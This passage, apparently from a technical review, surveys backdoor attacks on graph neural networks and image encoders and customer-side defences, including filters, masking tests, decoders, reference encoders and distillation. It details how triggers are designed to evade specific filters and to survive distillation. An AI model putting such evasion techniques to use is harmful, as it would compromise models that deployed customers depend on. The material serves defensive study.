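The UGBA attack trains its trigger generator to keep trigger nodes similar to the nodes they attach to. Yu and colleagues tested edge pruning against UGBA when they evaluated their own defence, DShield. On the Cora citation network, pruning reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.51 per cent with no defence to 54.47 per cent. The table compares this result with those for other attacks on the same dataset and type of GNN.

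| Attack | Trigger | ASR with no defence (%) | ASR with pruning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | Generated subgraph | 96.2 | 16.4 |
| SBA | Random subgraph | 53.1 | 30.3 |
| UGBA | Subgraph similar to its target | 97.5 | 54.5 |
| GB-FGSM | Single node | 97.3 | 57.0 |
| LGCB | Single node | 97.8 | 57.0 |
| GCBA | Altered features of the target node | 81.7 | 99.7 |
| EBA | Altered features of existing nodes | 71.8 | 100.0 |
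| PerCBA | Altered features of the target node | 84.9 | 69.0 |

Clean accuracy changed by less than three percentage points in every case. The contrast between GTA and UGBA fits the cosine example, since GTA doesn't limit how unusual its triggers look. But two attacks with single-node triggers did as well as UGBA, and Yu and colleagues don't describe either as matching features, so similarity to the target may explain only part of the 54.47 per cent.

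Pruning made GCBA and EBA more successful, but not PerCBA, which also alters features. Yu and colleagues suggest that pruning can remove normal edges and so give the poisoned nodes more influence. For example, if the trigger is in the target's own features and the target has four neighbours, a simple GNN that averages all five nodes gives those features a weight of one fifth. If the filter deletes three of the four edges, the weight rises to one half.

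The results also depend on the dataset. After pruning, UGBA's attack success rate was 66.9 per cent on PubMed but stayed above 95 per cent on Flickr and ogbn-arxiv.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reports a much worse result for pruning against UGBA on Cora, an ASR of 94.3 per cent. One likely reason is that its experiments pruned only the training graph, although the paper notes that the filter can also run when the model is in use. In both papers the defender trains the model. A customer of a hosted model gets it with the backdoor already in place and can prune only the graphs they submit.

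### A backdoor tied to embeddings

Research on graph foundation models provides a test closer to the customer's position. A developer pretrains such a model once on graphs from several fields, and users then adapt it to many tasks, often with only a few labelled examples. An attacker who tampers with the pretraining doesn't know what these tasks will be. A target label such as "legitimate account" may not exist until a bank adapts the model to detect fraud.

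*Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by tying triggers to embeddings. Its attack, GFM-BA, picks 500 points among the embeddings of the pretraining graphs, each as far as possible from those already picked. Points this widely spread will probably fall into different classes of a later task. A small network then learns to generate a three-node trigger that moves a given node's embedding to a given point. The attacker tries a few triggers on the deployed model and keeps one that produces the desired label.

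GFM-BA finds triggers that already work on the encoder, much like the "natural backdoor" on Cora, and doesn't change the encoder's weights. An attacker with a copy of a clean encoder and suitable graphs could therefore probably find such triggers.

Luo and colleagues tested only one input filter, which deletes edges with a cosine similarity below 0.1 from the triggered graphs. They tried it on three foundation models, each with five datasets of papers or products. For comparison, they included CrossBA, an earlier attack that uses one fixed trigger everywhere (*Cross-Context Backdoor Attacks against Graph Prompt Learning*). The figures below are averages over the datasets.

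| Foundation model | GFM-BA, no filter (%) | GFM-BA, filtered (%) | CrossBA, no filter (%) | CrossBA, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCOPE | 97.5 | 100.0 | 90.8 | 63.3 |
| SAMGPT | 100.0 | 87.7 | 96.8 | 67.7 |
| MDGPT | 99.5 | 86.8 | 90.4 | 50.1 |

The filter lowered CrossBA's ASR by 27 to 40 points but GFM-BA's by at most 13. This is unsurprising, because the loss used to train GFM-BA's generator includes

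−0.1 · cos(features of the target node, features of the trigger node).

The generator therefore learns to raise the same quantity that the filter checks. The test shows that an attacker can easily evade this filter, but not whether an attacker could evade filters that measure something else.

These ASRs measure how consistently triggered nodes end up in one class, whichever class that is. The ASR would therefore be 100 per cent if a filter damaged the graph so badly that every node got the same label. Clean accuracy after filtering would help to rule this out, but Luo and colleagues report it only without the filter. They also didn't test the filter against attacks that aim for a particular label, which are harder to carry out.

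The other defence Luo and colleagues tested, fine-tuning the encoder, requires write access to the weights. To help the backdoor survive this, GFM-BA trains the generator on copies of the encoder with random changes to the weights that fine-tuning is most likely to alter. After fine-tuning, the attack's ASR stayed between 96.0 and 99.3 per cent on the two models and three datasets tested. They didn't try a stronger repair such as GDetox, or any defence that queries the model.

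### Splitting the trigger between text and graph

Some foundation models work on graphs whose nodes carry text, such as paper abstracts. During training, the graph encoder learns to give each node an embedding close to a language model's embedding of the node's text. The system can then classify a node by comparing its graph embedding with the embedding of each class's description.

This arrangement protects against simple triggers. If an attacker adds a trigger subgraph to a node but leaves its text alone, training keeps moving the node's embedding back towards the clean text. If the attacker changes only the text, the graph embedding that determines the prediction hardly changes.

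*Trojaning the Alignment* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents STAG, an attack that attaches a subgraph to each poisoned node and inserts a fixed phrase into the node's text. The attacker also supplies the text encoder, which adds a learned sequence of vectors before every input. These vectors make the encoder map text containing the phrase near the target class, and the subgraph moves the graph embedding to the same region.

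Lin and colleagues measured the share of poisoned nodes in Cora whose embeddings were closer to the target class's text than to their true class's text. The share was 6 per cent with only the subgraph, 5 per cent with only the text trigger, and 97 per cent with both. It was also 6 per cent after training on clean data.

The text and the subgraph support each other, so neither has to be conspicuous. A language model writes several descriptions for the trigger nodes in the style of the target class, reusing keywords from the target node's own text. The attacker picks the description closest to the features the attack needs. Another loss term keeps the number of connections per node close to normal. A feature filter therefore finds plausible text, and a structure filter finds a fairly ordinary neighbourhood. Neither filter examines the text encoder, which holds another part of the attack.

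However, neither part of the trigger can replace the other. When Lin and colleagues left the graph part out of the attack's training, the attack success rate fell more than after any other change. A filter might therefore still work if it could find the trigger subgraph and reliably remove it.

They tested three filters, none of which needs the victim model. Pruning deletes edges between nodes whose cosine similarity is below 0.4. OD trains an autoencoder on the graph and deletes the 3 per cent of nodes that it reconstructs worst. DOMINANT does the same for edges. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three foundation models.

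| Filter | STAG, Cora (%) | STAG, ogbn-arxiv (%) | CrossBA, Cora (%) | CrossBA, ogbn-arxiv (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.0 | 97.4 | 33.7 | 35.3 |
| Pruning | 95.2 | 96.6 | 29.3 | 31.4 |
| OD | 96.6 | 97.3 | 29.7 | 26.5 |
| DOMINANT | 96.9 | 97.3 | 23.8 | 12.1 |

The filters lowered STAG's ASR by less than two points, and pruning lowered clean accuracy by about as much. Lin and colleagues also ran ONION, a text filter that uses a separate language model to delete words that make a sentence less fluent. It removed none of STAG's trigger words, but 33 per cent of those in PoisonPrompt, an older text attack. They present this as a test of the trigger nodes' text, so it is unclear whether it covers the fixed phrase in the target node. They do not report the ASR after ONION's deletions.

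### The attackers' choice of defences

Luo and colleagues and Lin and colleagues each chose which filters to test and how to set them, and both teams had an interest in seeing the filters fail. This is a serious problem with STAG, whose default settings have the attacker poison 40 per cent of the training nodes and attach eight trigger nodes to each. If the 40 per cent refers to all training nodes, about 650 papers in Cora carried triggers, and the roughly 5,200 trigger nodes were nearly twice as many as the 2,708 papers in the original dataset.

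Deleting 3 per cent of the nodes in this enlarged graph removes about 240, so even a perfect detector would have left more than 95 per cent of the trigger nodes in place. If OD was applied to the training graph, its poor result could therefore be due to the 3 per cent limit rather than STAG's stealth. Lin and colleagues don't specify whether they filtered the training graph, the test graph or both. They found that STAG also works well at lower poisoning rates, but they report this only for tests without filters.

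Defence developers have the opposite interest. The Cora figures for pruning come from Yu and colleagues, who compared pruning with their own method and don't give the similarity threshold they used.

Despite this bias, one attack that gets past a sensibly configured filter is enough to show that the filter can't be relied on alone. The size of the failure is less informative, because a different threshold or a larger deletion budget might have changed it. Neither team tested voting over subgraphs or searching for triggers by queries, so these studies provide no evidence of how those defenses would have performed. *GraphProt*'s vote wouldn't have applied directly, because it labels whole graphs and both attacks target single nodes.

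### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* tests its defence, PRAETORIAN, against several such attacks. Each is meant to weaken one or both of the defence's signals (ease of reconstruction and influence on neighbours), or the step that turns those signals into a list of suspects.

| What the attacker changes | ASR with no defence (%) | ASR with PRAETORIAN (%) |
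|---|---|---|
| One-node triggers on nodes already in the target class | 53.7 | 18.1 |
| Triggers optimised against a model with the defence's architecture | 72.3 | 3.0 |
| Triggers optimised by running the whole defence repeatedly | 98.1 | 0.0 |
| Weak triggers in training, full-strength triggers in use | 85.3 | 0.0 |
| Several target classes at once | 96.0 | 2.2 |

The one-node attack is the most successful in the table because a single node has no other trigger nodes to be consistent with, and the poisoned nodes' labels are correct. Poisoning more nodes made the attack easier to detect. PRAETORIAN found only about a quarter of the triggers when the attacker poisoned ten nodes, but about 60 per cent when the attacker poisoned 40, and ASR fell to 0.4 per cent.

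Another attack can defeat PRAETORIAN by adding strong random noise to the trigger nodes' features, which makes them hard to reconstruct, and spreading the backdoor over many poisoned nodes. On Cora, this kept ASR above 80 per cent in some settings, occasionally with little loss of clean accuracy, but it required many noisy nodes. The developers suggest checking for such insertions by counting connections, which a customer could do without access to the model.

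These tests are a good example to follow because they target each part of the defence, report a case where it fails, and describe what the attacker has to do to succeed. They still don't establish the worst case. The search with full knowledge ended at 0 per cent, even though an attacker who can run the whole defence could choose the one-node attack. The search missed that option because it kept the set of trigger nodes fixed and changed only their features and the edges among them.

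Yu and colleagues ran a similar test on DShield. Their attacker trains triggers against an imitation of the self-supervised model that DShield uses to find poisoned nodes. On Cora, DShield reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 84.5 to 4.4 per cent, but clean accuracy also fell by seven points. On PubMed, the ASR with DShield was 32.6 per cent, but a model trained without poisoning gave 40.2 per cent, so the result isn't evidence that the attack evaded DShield.

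They argue that the attacker is at a disadvantage because the defender trains the self-supervised model after the attacker has finished the triggers. The attacker can imitate that model but can't know its exact weights. Edge pruning lacks this protection because its formula is public, so an attacker can calculate the similarity of any trigger without access to the defender's system.

It is unclear whether any output-only graph defence has faced comparable tests. *GraphProt* mainly tested three attacks that were older than the defence. It also varied the trigger's size and showed that large triggers defeat the vote, but that is different from designing a trigger against the vote. An obvious adaptive attack would cut triggered graphs into random pieces during training and give every piece the target label. Fragments of the trigger might then activate the backdoor, and the vote depends on them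 not doing so.

Tests of random smoothing, a method similar to voting, give some reason for concern. Yu and colleagues tested a version that trains the model on randomly sampled subgraphs. On Cora, this lowered SBA's ASR from 53.1 to 8.1 per cent, but UGBA's only from 97.5 to 90.4 per cent, although UGBA wasn't designed to defeat smoothing. On Flickr, with one type of GNN, it reduced ASR to zero for all seven attacks that change labels. But clean accuracy was exactly 40.35 per cent in all seven cases, which suggests that the model was giving every node the same label.

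*GraphProt*'s certificate depends less on such tests because it holds even against an attacker who knows the defence. It can cover triggers up to about the size of GFM-BA's, which have three nodes, but like the vote, it doesn't apply to attacks on single nodes.

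## Correcting embeddings and training a replacement model

GraphProt takes a vote over the labels of subgraphs, but some services return only embeddings. A customer can train a classifier on the embeddings and use its labels in the vote. Four defences for image encoders instead work on the embeddings directly. TrojanDec and BackdoorIDS hide parts of the input and measure how the embedding changes. DeDe tries to rebuild the input from its embedding, and the Platonic Representation Defense compares the embedding with those of other encoders. None of the four papers tests its defence on graphs.

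A customer can also give up on the hosted model and use its outputs to train a replacement.

### Hiding parts of an image

In *TrojanDec*, Liu, Wang and Jia (2025) assume a customer who can submit images and receive embeddings, but has no clean data and knows nothing about the encoder. For a 32-by-32-pixel image, the defender covers a 15-by-15 square with random colours, queries the encoder, moves the square by one pixel and repeats. This gives 18 × 18 = 324 covered copies. The defender then computes the cosine similarity between each copy's embedding and the original image's.

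In a triggered image, the trigger largely determines the embedding, so the embedding changes a lot when a square covers at least a quarter of the trigger and almost not at all when the square misses it. Clean images don't show this split. In one of the paper's triggered examples, most similarities were below 0.7 when the square covered that much of the trigger and above 0.9 when it missed.

The defender needs a test for whether the similarities form one group or two. Splitting any set of numbers in two makes each group tighter, so the test compares the improvement with that for random numbers:

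G(K) = average of log W*(K) − log W(K).

W(K) is the spread remaining within groups after sorting the similarities into K groups, and W*(K) is the same quantity for evenly distributed random numbers. Suppose that splitting one group into two reduces the spread from 4 to 1 for the random numbers and from 4 to 0.1 for the similarities. Then G(1) = 0 and G(2) = log 10 ≈ 2.3. The image counts as triggered because G(2) exceeds G(1) by more than an allowance for sampling error.

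To repair a flagged image, the defender takes the covered copy whose embedding is least similar to the original's, since its square probably hides the trigger. A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, then fills in the square. The method depends on a diffusion model trained on images, although Liu and colleagues call it data-free.

The main tests used the BadEncoder attack on six combinations of training data and task. TrojanDec missed at most 1.1 per cent of triggered images and lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points. In four of the six, it cut the attack success rate (ASR) from nearly 100 per cent to below 4 per cent. In the other two, both involving reading house numbers, the ASR was still 19 and 26 per cent, but clean encoders had similar ASRs of 23 and 24 per cent.

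TrojanDec assumes that the trigger is a patch. It still worked when the patch was slightly larger than the square, because covering a quarter of the trigger is enough. It worked less well when the attacker put the patch in a random place. On a satellite-image task, the ASR was then 21 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for a clean encoder.

*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also covers faint triggers that spread over the whole image. The defender divides the image into 256 patches and hides them one after another in random order, querying the model after each. The method uses the first three-quarters of this sequence, or about 190 queries. As patches disappear, a clean image's embedding changes gradually, whereas a triggered image's embedding hardly changes until the trigger stops working, and then jumps.

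To find the jump, the defender measures the average distance among the first five embeddings and multiplies it by a constant to get a radius. A clustering algorithm groups embeddings that lie within this radius of one another. For a triggered image, the first five embeddings are almost identical, so the radius is small and the jump splits the sequence into more than one cluster. The defender treats any image whose embeddings form more than one cluster as suspicious.

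| Attack | Triggered images flagged (%) | Clean images flagged (%) | ASR after filtering (%) | Clean accuracy, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 95.8 | 17.4 | 4.5 | 79.1, 65.7 |
| Drupe | 82.8 | 19.2 | 7.6 | 75.0, 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 encoder | 93.1 | 28.4 | 6.9 | 57.5, 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, ViT encoder | 95.8 | 25.8 | 4.1 | 61.4, 46.9 |

The false alarms are a serious problem because BackdoorIDS detects triggers but can't correct them. In these tests, 5 per cent of the images carried a trigger, so at the rates in the last row, 1,000 images would produce about 48 correct flags and 245 false ones. On images of house numbers, with an encoder attacked by BadEncoder, TrojanDec flagged fewer than 1 per cent of clean images and BackdoorIDS flagged 17 per cent. But the two were tested on different encoders, and Huang and colleagues don't include TrojanDec in their comparison.

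BackdoorIDS also requires a little knowledge of the encoder. Huang and colleagues set the constant to 5 for small encoders and 50 for large pre-trained ones, and recommend a large value if the defender doesn't know which kind the encoder is.

### Rebuilding the image from its embedding

Hou, Li and Yao (2024), in *DeDe*, train a decoder that receives an image's embedding together with a random 10 per cent of the image, and has to reproduce the whole. Training minimises

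‖ x − D( f(x), visible part of x ) ‖²,

where f is the suspect encoder and D the decoder. In use, the defender shows the decoder only 1 per cent of the image, so the reconstruction depends mainly on the embedding. If a picture of a cat carries a trigger for "aeroplane", its embedding is that of an aeroplane and the decoder produces something unlike the cat. The defender flags any image whose error is more than 1.5 times the average error in training.

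Hou and colleagues describe a user who has downloaded the encoder, but their algorithm updates only the decoder. A customer could therefore query the hosted encoder once for each training image, store the embeddings and train the decoder on their own computer. The training images need no labels, and a small share may carry triggers.

One measure of a detector is the chance that a random triggered image has a larger error than a random clean one. For DeDe, this chance was 91 to 100 per cent against five attacks when the training images resembled the encoder's, and 80 to 100 per cent when they came from another collection.

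The detection rates look less reliable. In nine of the ten results, the percentages of triggered and clean images flagged add up to almost 100, for example 93.1 and 6.9 for BadEncoder. This suggests the reported threshold was the one at which both kinds of error are equally common, which a defender can't find without known triggered images. In Huang and colleagues' tests, DeDe flagged 89 per cent of BadEncoder's triggered images and 18.5 per cent of clean ones. Against an attack on an image-captioning model, it flagged only 7 per cent of triggered images.

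A good detector may not provide a way to correct what it detects. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried adjusting triggered embeddings until DeDe's decoder reproduced the images more accurately. Strong enough adjustments moved the embeddings away from the target class and reduced the ASR to zero, but the share of triggered images that got their true label never exceeded 0.2 per cent.

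### Comparing an embedding with those of other encoders

The Platonic Representation Defense gets the missing information from encoders that other people have trained. It builds on the hypothesis that large models trained independently on different data learn similar representations of the world. Chen and colleagues compared which images eight image models represented as similar, and found substantial agreement among the trained models but almost none among untrained copies of the same designs. If two trusted encoders represent an image as a cat and the suspect encoder represents it as an aeroplane, the disagreement is evidence of a trigger.

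Different encoders produce vectors of different lengths, so the defender trains a network to map them all into one space. There it computes a compatibility score,

score = α · (average cosine similarity between the suspect and the references) + β,

with α and β learned in training. The training data are clean, unlabelled images. Embeddings of the same image should get a high score, and embeddings of different images a low one. With α = 20 and β = −10, for example, similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to two references give a score of 7, and similarities of 0.3 and 0.2 give −5. The defender needs no examples of triggers, because mismatched clean images serve as substitutes.

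A second network corrects the embeddings. During training, the defender adds random noise to the suspect encoder's embedding of a clean image, and the network learns to recover the original embedding from the noisy version and the reference embeddings. As a simplified example with a single number, suppose the estimate from the references is 2, with a variance of 1, and the suspect encoder gives 8. If the noise has a variance of 9, the best estimate is (9 × 2 + 1 × 8) / 10 = 2.6, close to the reference estimate. With little noise, it would stay near 8. The defender applies the network in 20 steps, going from a high assumed noise level to a low one.

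Chen and colleagues tested seven attacks on an encoder trained on images alone. Their correction cut the average ASR from 99.2 to 3.4 per cent and raised the share of triggered images that got their true label from 0.6 to 66.5 per cent. Clean accuracy was 77.5 per cent, slightly higher than with no defence. For two attacks on an encoder trained on images and captions, the correction cut the ASR to zero, and 54.8 per cent of triggered images got their true label.

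They also prove that, with an ideal score, the average gap between matched and mismatched embeddings is at least the mutual information between the suspect encoder and the references. Mutual information measures how much one embedding reveals about the other, so the bound is zero if the encoders have nothing in common. The proof concerns embeddings of randomly chosen other images, so it covers triggered embeddings only to the extent that they resemble the embeddings of such images.

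The method depends on references that the attacker hasn't compromised. In a test with four references, compromising SigLIP2 alone raised the ASR from zero to 25.7 per cent and cut clean accuracy from 62.5 to 32.7 per cent. Compromising any one of the other three left the ASR at zero. With two compromised references, the ASR ranged from 0 to 78 per cent.

A customer with trusted encoders for the same inputs could more simply train a classifier on those and drop the suspect encoder. Chen and colleagues compare their method with other defences but not with this approach. Correction makes most sense if the suspect encoder is better than the trusted ones at the customer's task, or if other systems already depend on its embeddings.

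### What each method needs

| Method | Queries to the suspect encoder | Other requirements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrojanDec | About 325 per small image | A diffusion model | Flags and repairs the image |
| BackdoorIDS | About 190 per image | A constant suited to the encoder | Flags the image |
| DeDe | One per training image, then one per input | Unlabelled images | Flags the image |
| Platonic Representation Defense | One per training image, then one per input | Clean images and trusted encoders | Flags and corrects the embedding |

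All four can run without the suspect encoder's weights, gradients or hidden layers. But they require the customer to have the input, so the merchant in the earlier payment example couldn't use any of them. A customer who can see the graph but can't edit it could still use the last two.

### Hiding parts of a graph

The nearest equivalent of covering a square is to hide a node and its neighbours, by deleting them or setting their features to zero. If the trigger's nodes are densely connected, as in SBA, hiding one of them and its neighbours removes most of the trigger. Hiding features one group at a time could do the same for triggers like SPEAR's.

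There are two reasons to think the signal might exist. First, Sui and colleagues' edge-deletion tests suggest that triggers often depend on a few specific edges, which is the kind of dependence TrojanDec looks for, although the tests measured labels rather than embeddings. Second, contrastive training already rewards encoders for ignoring random edge deletions, so a clean graph's embedding should change only gradually as the graph loses a few edges.

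Small graphs have too few parts for BackdoorIDS as it stands. Its first five embeddings come from the original and four partly hidden versions, which in a 16-node molecule would hide up to a quarter of the nodes. If five of the 16 nodes belong to a trigger, there is only an 18 per cent chance that none of the first four hidden nodes is part of it. The trigger might so fail before the defender has measured how stable the embedding is. An image has 256 patches, so the risk of hiding a one-patch trigger this early is about 2 per cent.

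A harder problem is that hiding part of a graph can change its meaning. An image of a cat still shows a cat when one ear is covered, but removing the oxygen atom from ethanol turns it into ethane, a gas. Some chemical groups largely determine whether a molecule is toxic, so hiding such a group should produce the same sudden change as hiding a trigger. A masking defence could therefore raise false alarms for the molecules that matter most. In a social or payment network, removing a few links is less likely to change the correct answer, unless one of them leads to a known fraudster. GraphProt's subgraph sampling has the same weakness, but its vote can outweigh a few altered subgraphs. TrojanDec and BackdoorIDS instead treat a sudden change as evidence of an attack.

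Graphs might be easier to repair than images. Cutting a trigger out of an image leaves a hole, which is unusual input for an encoder, but a social network with three accounts removed is still an ordinary network, so the defender may not have to fill the gap. This works if the attacker added nodes. If the trigger overwrote existing connections, deleting it won't restore them.

### Decoders and reference encoders for graphs

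DeDe would probably adapt best to node classification. A decoder could try to reconstruct a node's features from its embedding and a few visible features, and the error should be large for a node with a trigger for another class. Reconstructing a whole graph is harder to score because a graph's nodes can be listed in any order. The decoder might reproduce a molecule correctly but list its atoms in a different order, so the defender would have to match the atoms before comparing them.

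The Platonic Representation Defense requires independent encoders that accept the same inputs. These are easy to find for photographs, since every image encoder takes pixels. But graph encoders often take features that exist in only one dataset. For example, an encoder for Cora takes that dataset's word indicators, and a bank's encoder takes the bank's own account data.

Molecules are the most promising case because atoms and bonds mean the same thing everywhere, and public encoders exist, like the one Xi and colleagues used to test GTA. Papers and products come next because several foundation models cover them. For graphs whose nodes carry text, an ordinary language model might also serve as a reference. Chen and colleagues found that their method remained effective when image captions replaced reference images, and a paper's abstract could be used similarly. A customer is unlikely to find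 any independent encoder for a private payment network.

Even where references exist, they may not be independent. Two encoders could share a backdoor if they were trained on the same poisoned public dataset or fine-tuned from the same release. Graph encoders may also agree with each other less than image encoders do. A customer could check this agreement using only clean graphs and the encoders' outputs, by testing whether the encoders treat the same graphs as similar.

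References can only restore the answer a clean model would give to the triggered graph. A five-atom trigger turns a 16-atom molecule into a different one, whereas a small patch on a photograph leaves the rest of the image intact. Trusted encoders would often be wrong about such altered graphs, as the clean model was in Zhang and colleagues' Bitcoin tests.

### Training a replacement from queries

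Yang and colleagues suggest two ways to remove a backdoor without access to the model's parameters or data, though they don't test either. The first is to construct artificial graphs by querying the model, then retrain or fine-tune it on them. For a hosted model, this means training a new model. The second is to distil a new, clean model from the suspicious one.

Constructing training graphs by querying the original model risks reproducing the backdoor trigger. A simple procedure would start with a random graph and keep every change that raises the model's score for a chosen class. If that class is the attacker's target, the easiest way to get a high score may be to rebuild the trigger. The replacement model would then learn the trigger from its training data.

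Distillation can use real graphs. If the service returns embeddings, the customer trains a student S to minimise

average over all queries G of ‖ S(G) − T(G) ‖²,

where T is the hosted model. A model with two inputs shows why the backdoor might not carry over. Suppose T = 2x₁ + 10x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The student computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In clean queries x₂ is always 0, so w₂ never affects the error and training never changes it. A student that starts with w₂ = 0 learns to set w₁ to 2 and ignores the trigger. A student that starts as a copy of T has w₂ = 10 and keeps it.

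This may partly explain why logit distillation failed in the GDetox ablations. The separation is less clean in real networks because the same weights respond to many features.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (2022) found that a student image model trained on a suspicious teacher's predictions for clean images learns the teacher's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The images can even come from classes that the teacher never saw in training. However, the method initialises the student layer by layer, which probably requires the teacher's weights, so a customer would have to skip that step. Han and colleagues' results are less encouraging, because even their students that started from random weights kept part of the backdoor.

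### How a student can inherit the backdoor

The most obvious way for the backdoor to reach the student is through the queries. If a few of them contain the trigger, the teacher labels them with the target class and the student learns to associate the two. SBA poisons 5 per cent of the training graphs, so a similar share of the queries could be enough to plant the backdoor again. Fraud data are especially risky because a customer's records may include real attacks. Public datasets are not necessarily safer, because the graph contrastive attack works by publishing a poisoned one.

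A student can learn a backdoor even from a clean teacher. Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, altered images so that a clean teacher assigned them to the target class, and added a trigger. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class, while the teacher was unaffected. A customer who collects queries from an untrusted source could therefore train a replacement that is worse than the original model.

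Clean queries may not keep a backdoor out of the replacement model if the attacker expects distillation. *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors* (2026) argues that a student distilled on clean images inherits a backdoor only if the trigger occurs naturally in those images, so its attack searches the data for patterns to use as triggers. In a graph, a common ring of atoms or a triangle of mutual friends could be such a trigger. It would also activate the backdoor by accident on some clean graphs, which limits how common a pattern the attacker can choose.

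For language models, *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) similarly reports that existing backdoors don't reliably survive distillation but that backdoors designed to survive it do. The attacker can anticipate which open datasets people will use as queries. A customer may gain some protection by querying the model with graphs the attacker is unlikely to have anticipated.

Research on watermarks suggests that a replacement model may either lose a backdoor or inherit it. Some owners plant a harmless backdoor in their model so that they can recognise stolen copies. Yang and colleagues explain that an ordinary watermark may not pass to the copy, because the model learns it separately from its main task. Developers have therefore used a training loss that makes normal and watermarked inputs share internal features, so that a thief can't copy the main task without the watermark. An attacker who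 controls training could use this technique to make a malicious backdoor more likely to pass to a replacement model.

### Copying a hosted graph model

Research on model theft shows that an attacker can build a working copy of a graph model using only queries. *Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) describes the basic case, where the attacker queries a hosted GNN and trains a surrogate on its outputs. A customer who suspects a backdoor would follow the same steps to train a replacement model.

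*GraphIP-Bench* (2026) compares twelve such attacks on ten datasets. It measures accuracy and fidelity, which is how often the copy gives the same answer as the original. In one family of attacks, fidelity rose quickly up to about half of the query budget and then levelled off, so a customer might not gain much from further queries. The customer can't tell from fidelity on clean graphs whether the copy has the backdoor. The ideal replacement would agree with the original on clean graphs and disagree on triggered ones.

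If the service returns embeddings, the closest precedent is *A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* (2025). In that paper, the attacker submits subgraphs from public datasets and trains a new encoder to reproduce the returned embeddings. One scenario allows unlimited queries, while another sets a fixed limit, so the attacker must choose the most useful nodes or subgraphs.

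Training a replacement can cost less over time than filtering. Distilling a model from 5,000 graphs takes 5,000 queries, as many as GraphProt needs to answer 1,000 requests with five votes each. After that, the customer pays for no more queries. The customer could also run GDetox or GraphNAD on the replacement in case some of the backdoor has survived.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive in students trained from scratch comes from images and language, not graphs. Researchers could test this directly with few resources by planting SBA, GTA and a feature-based trigger in several graph models, distilling each model into a randomly initialised student using clean graphs, and comparing the student's ASR with a clean model's.

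The provider's terms of service may forbid a customer from copying the model. Yang and colleagues describe extraction as a violation of the provider's copyright and a way to avoid fees, and a defensive motive might not change that. The customer could ask for permission. An honest provider that is worried about its training data has good reason to agree, though it could also repair the model itself with white-box methods.
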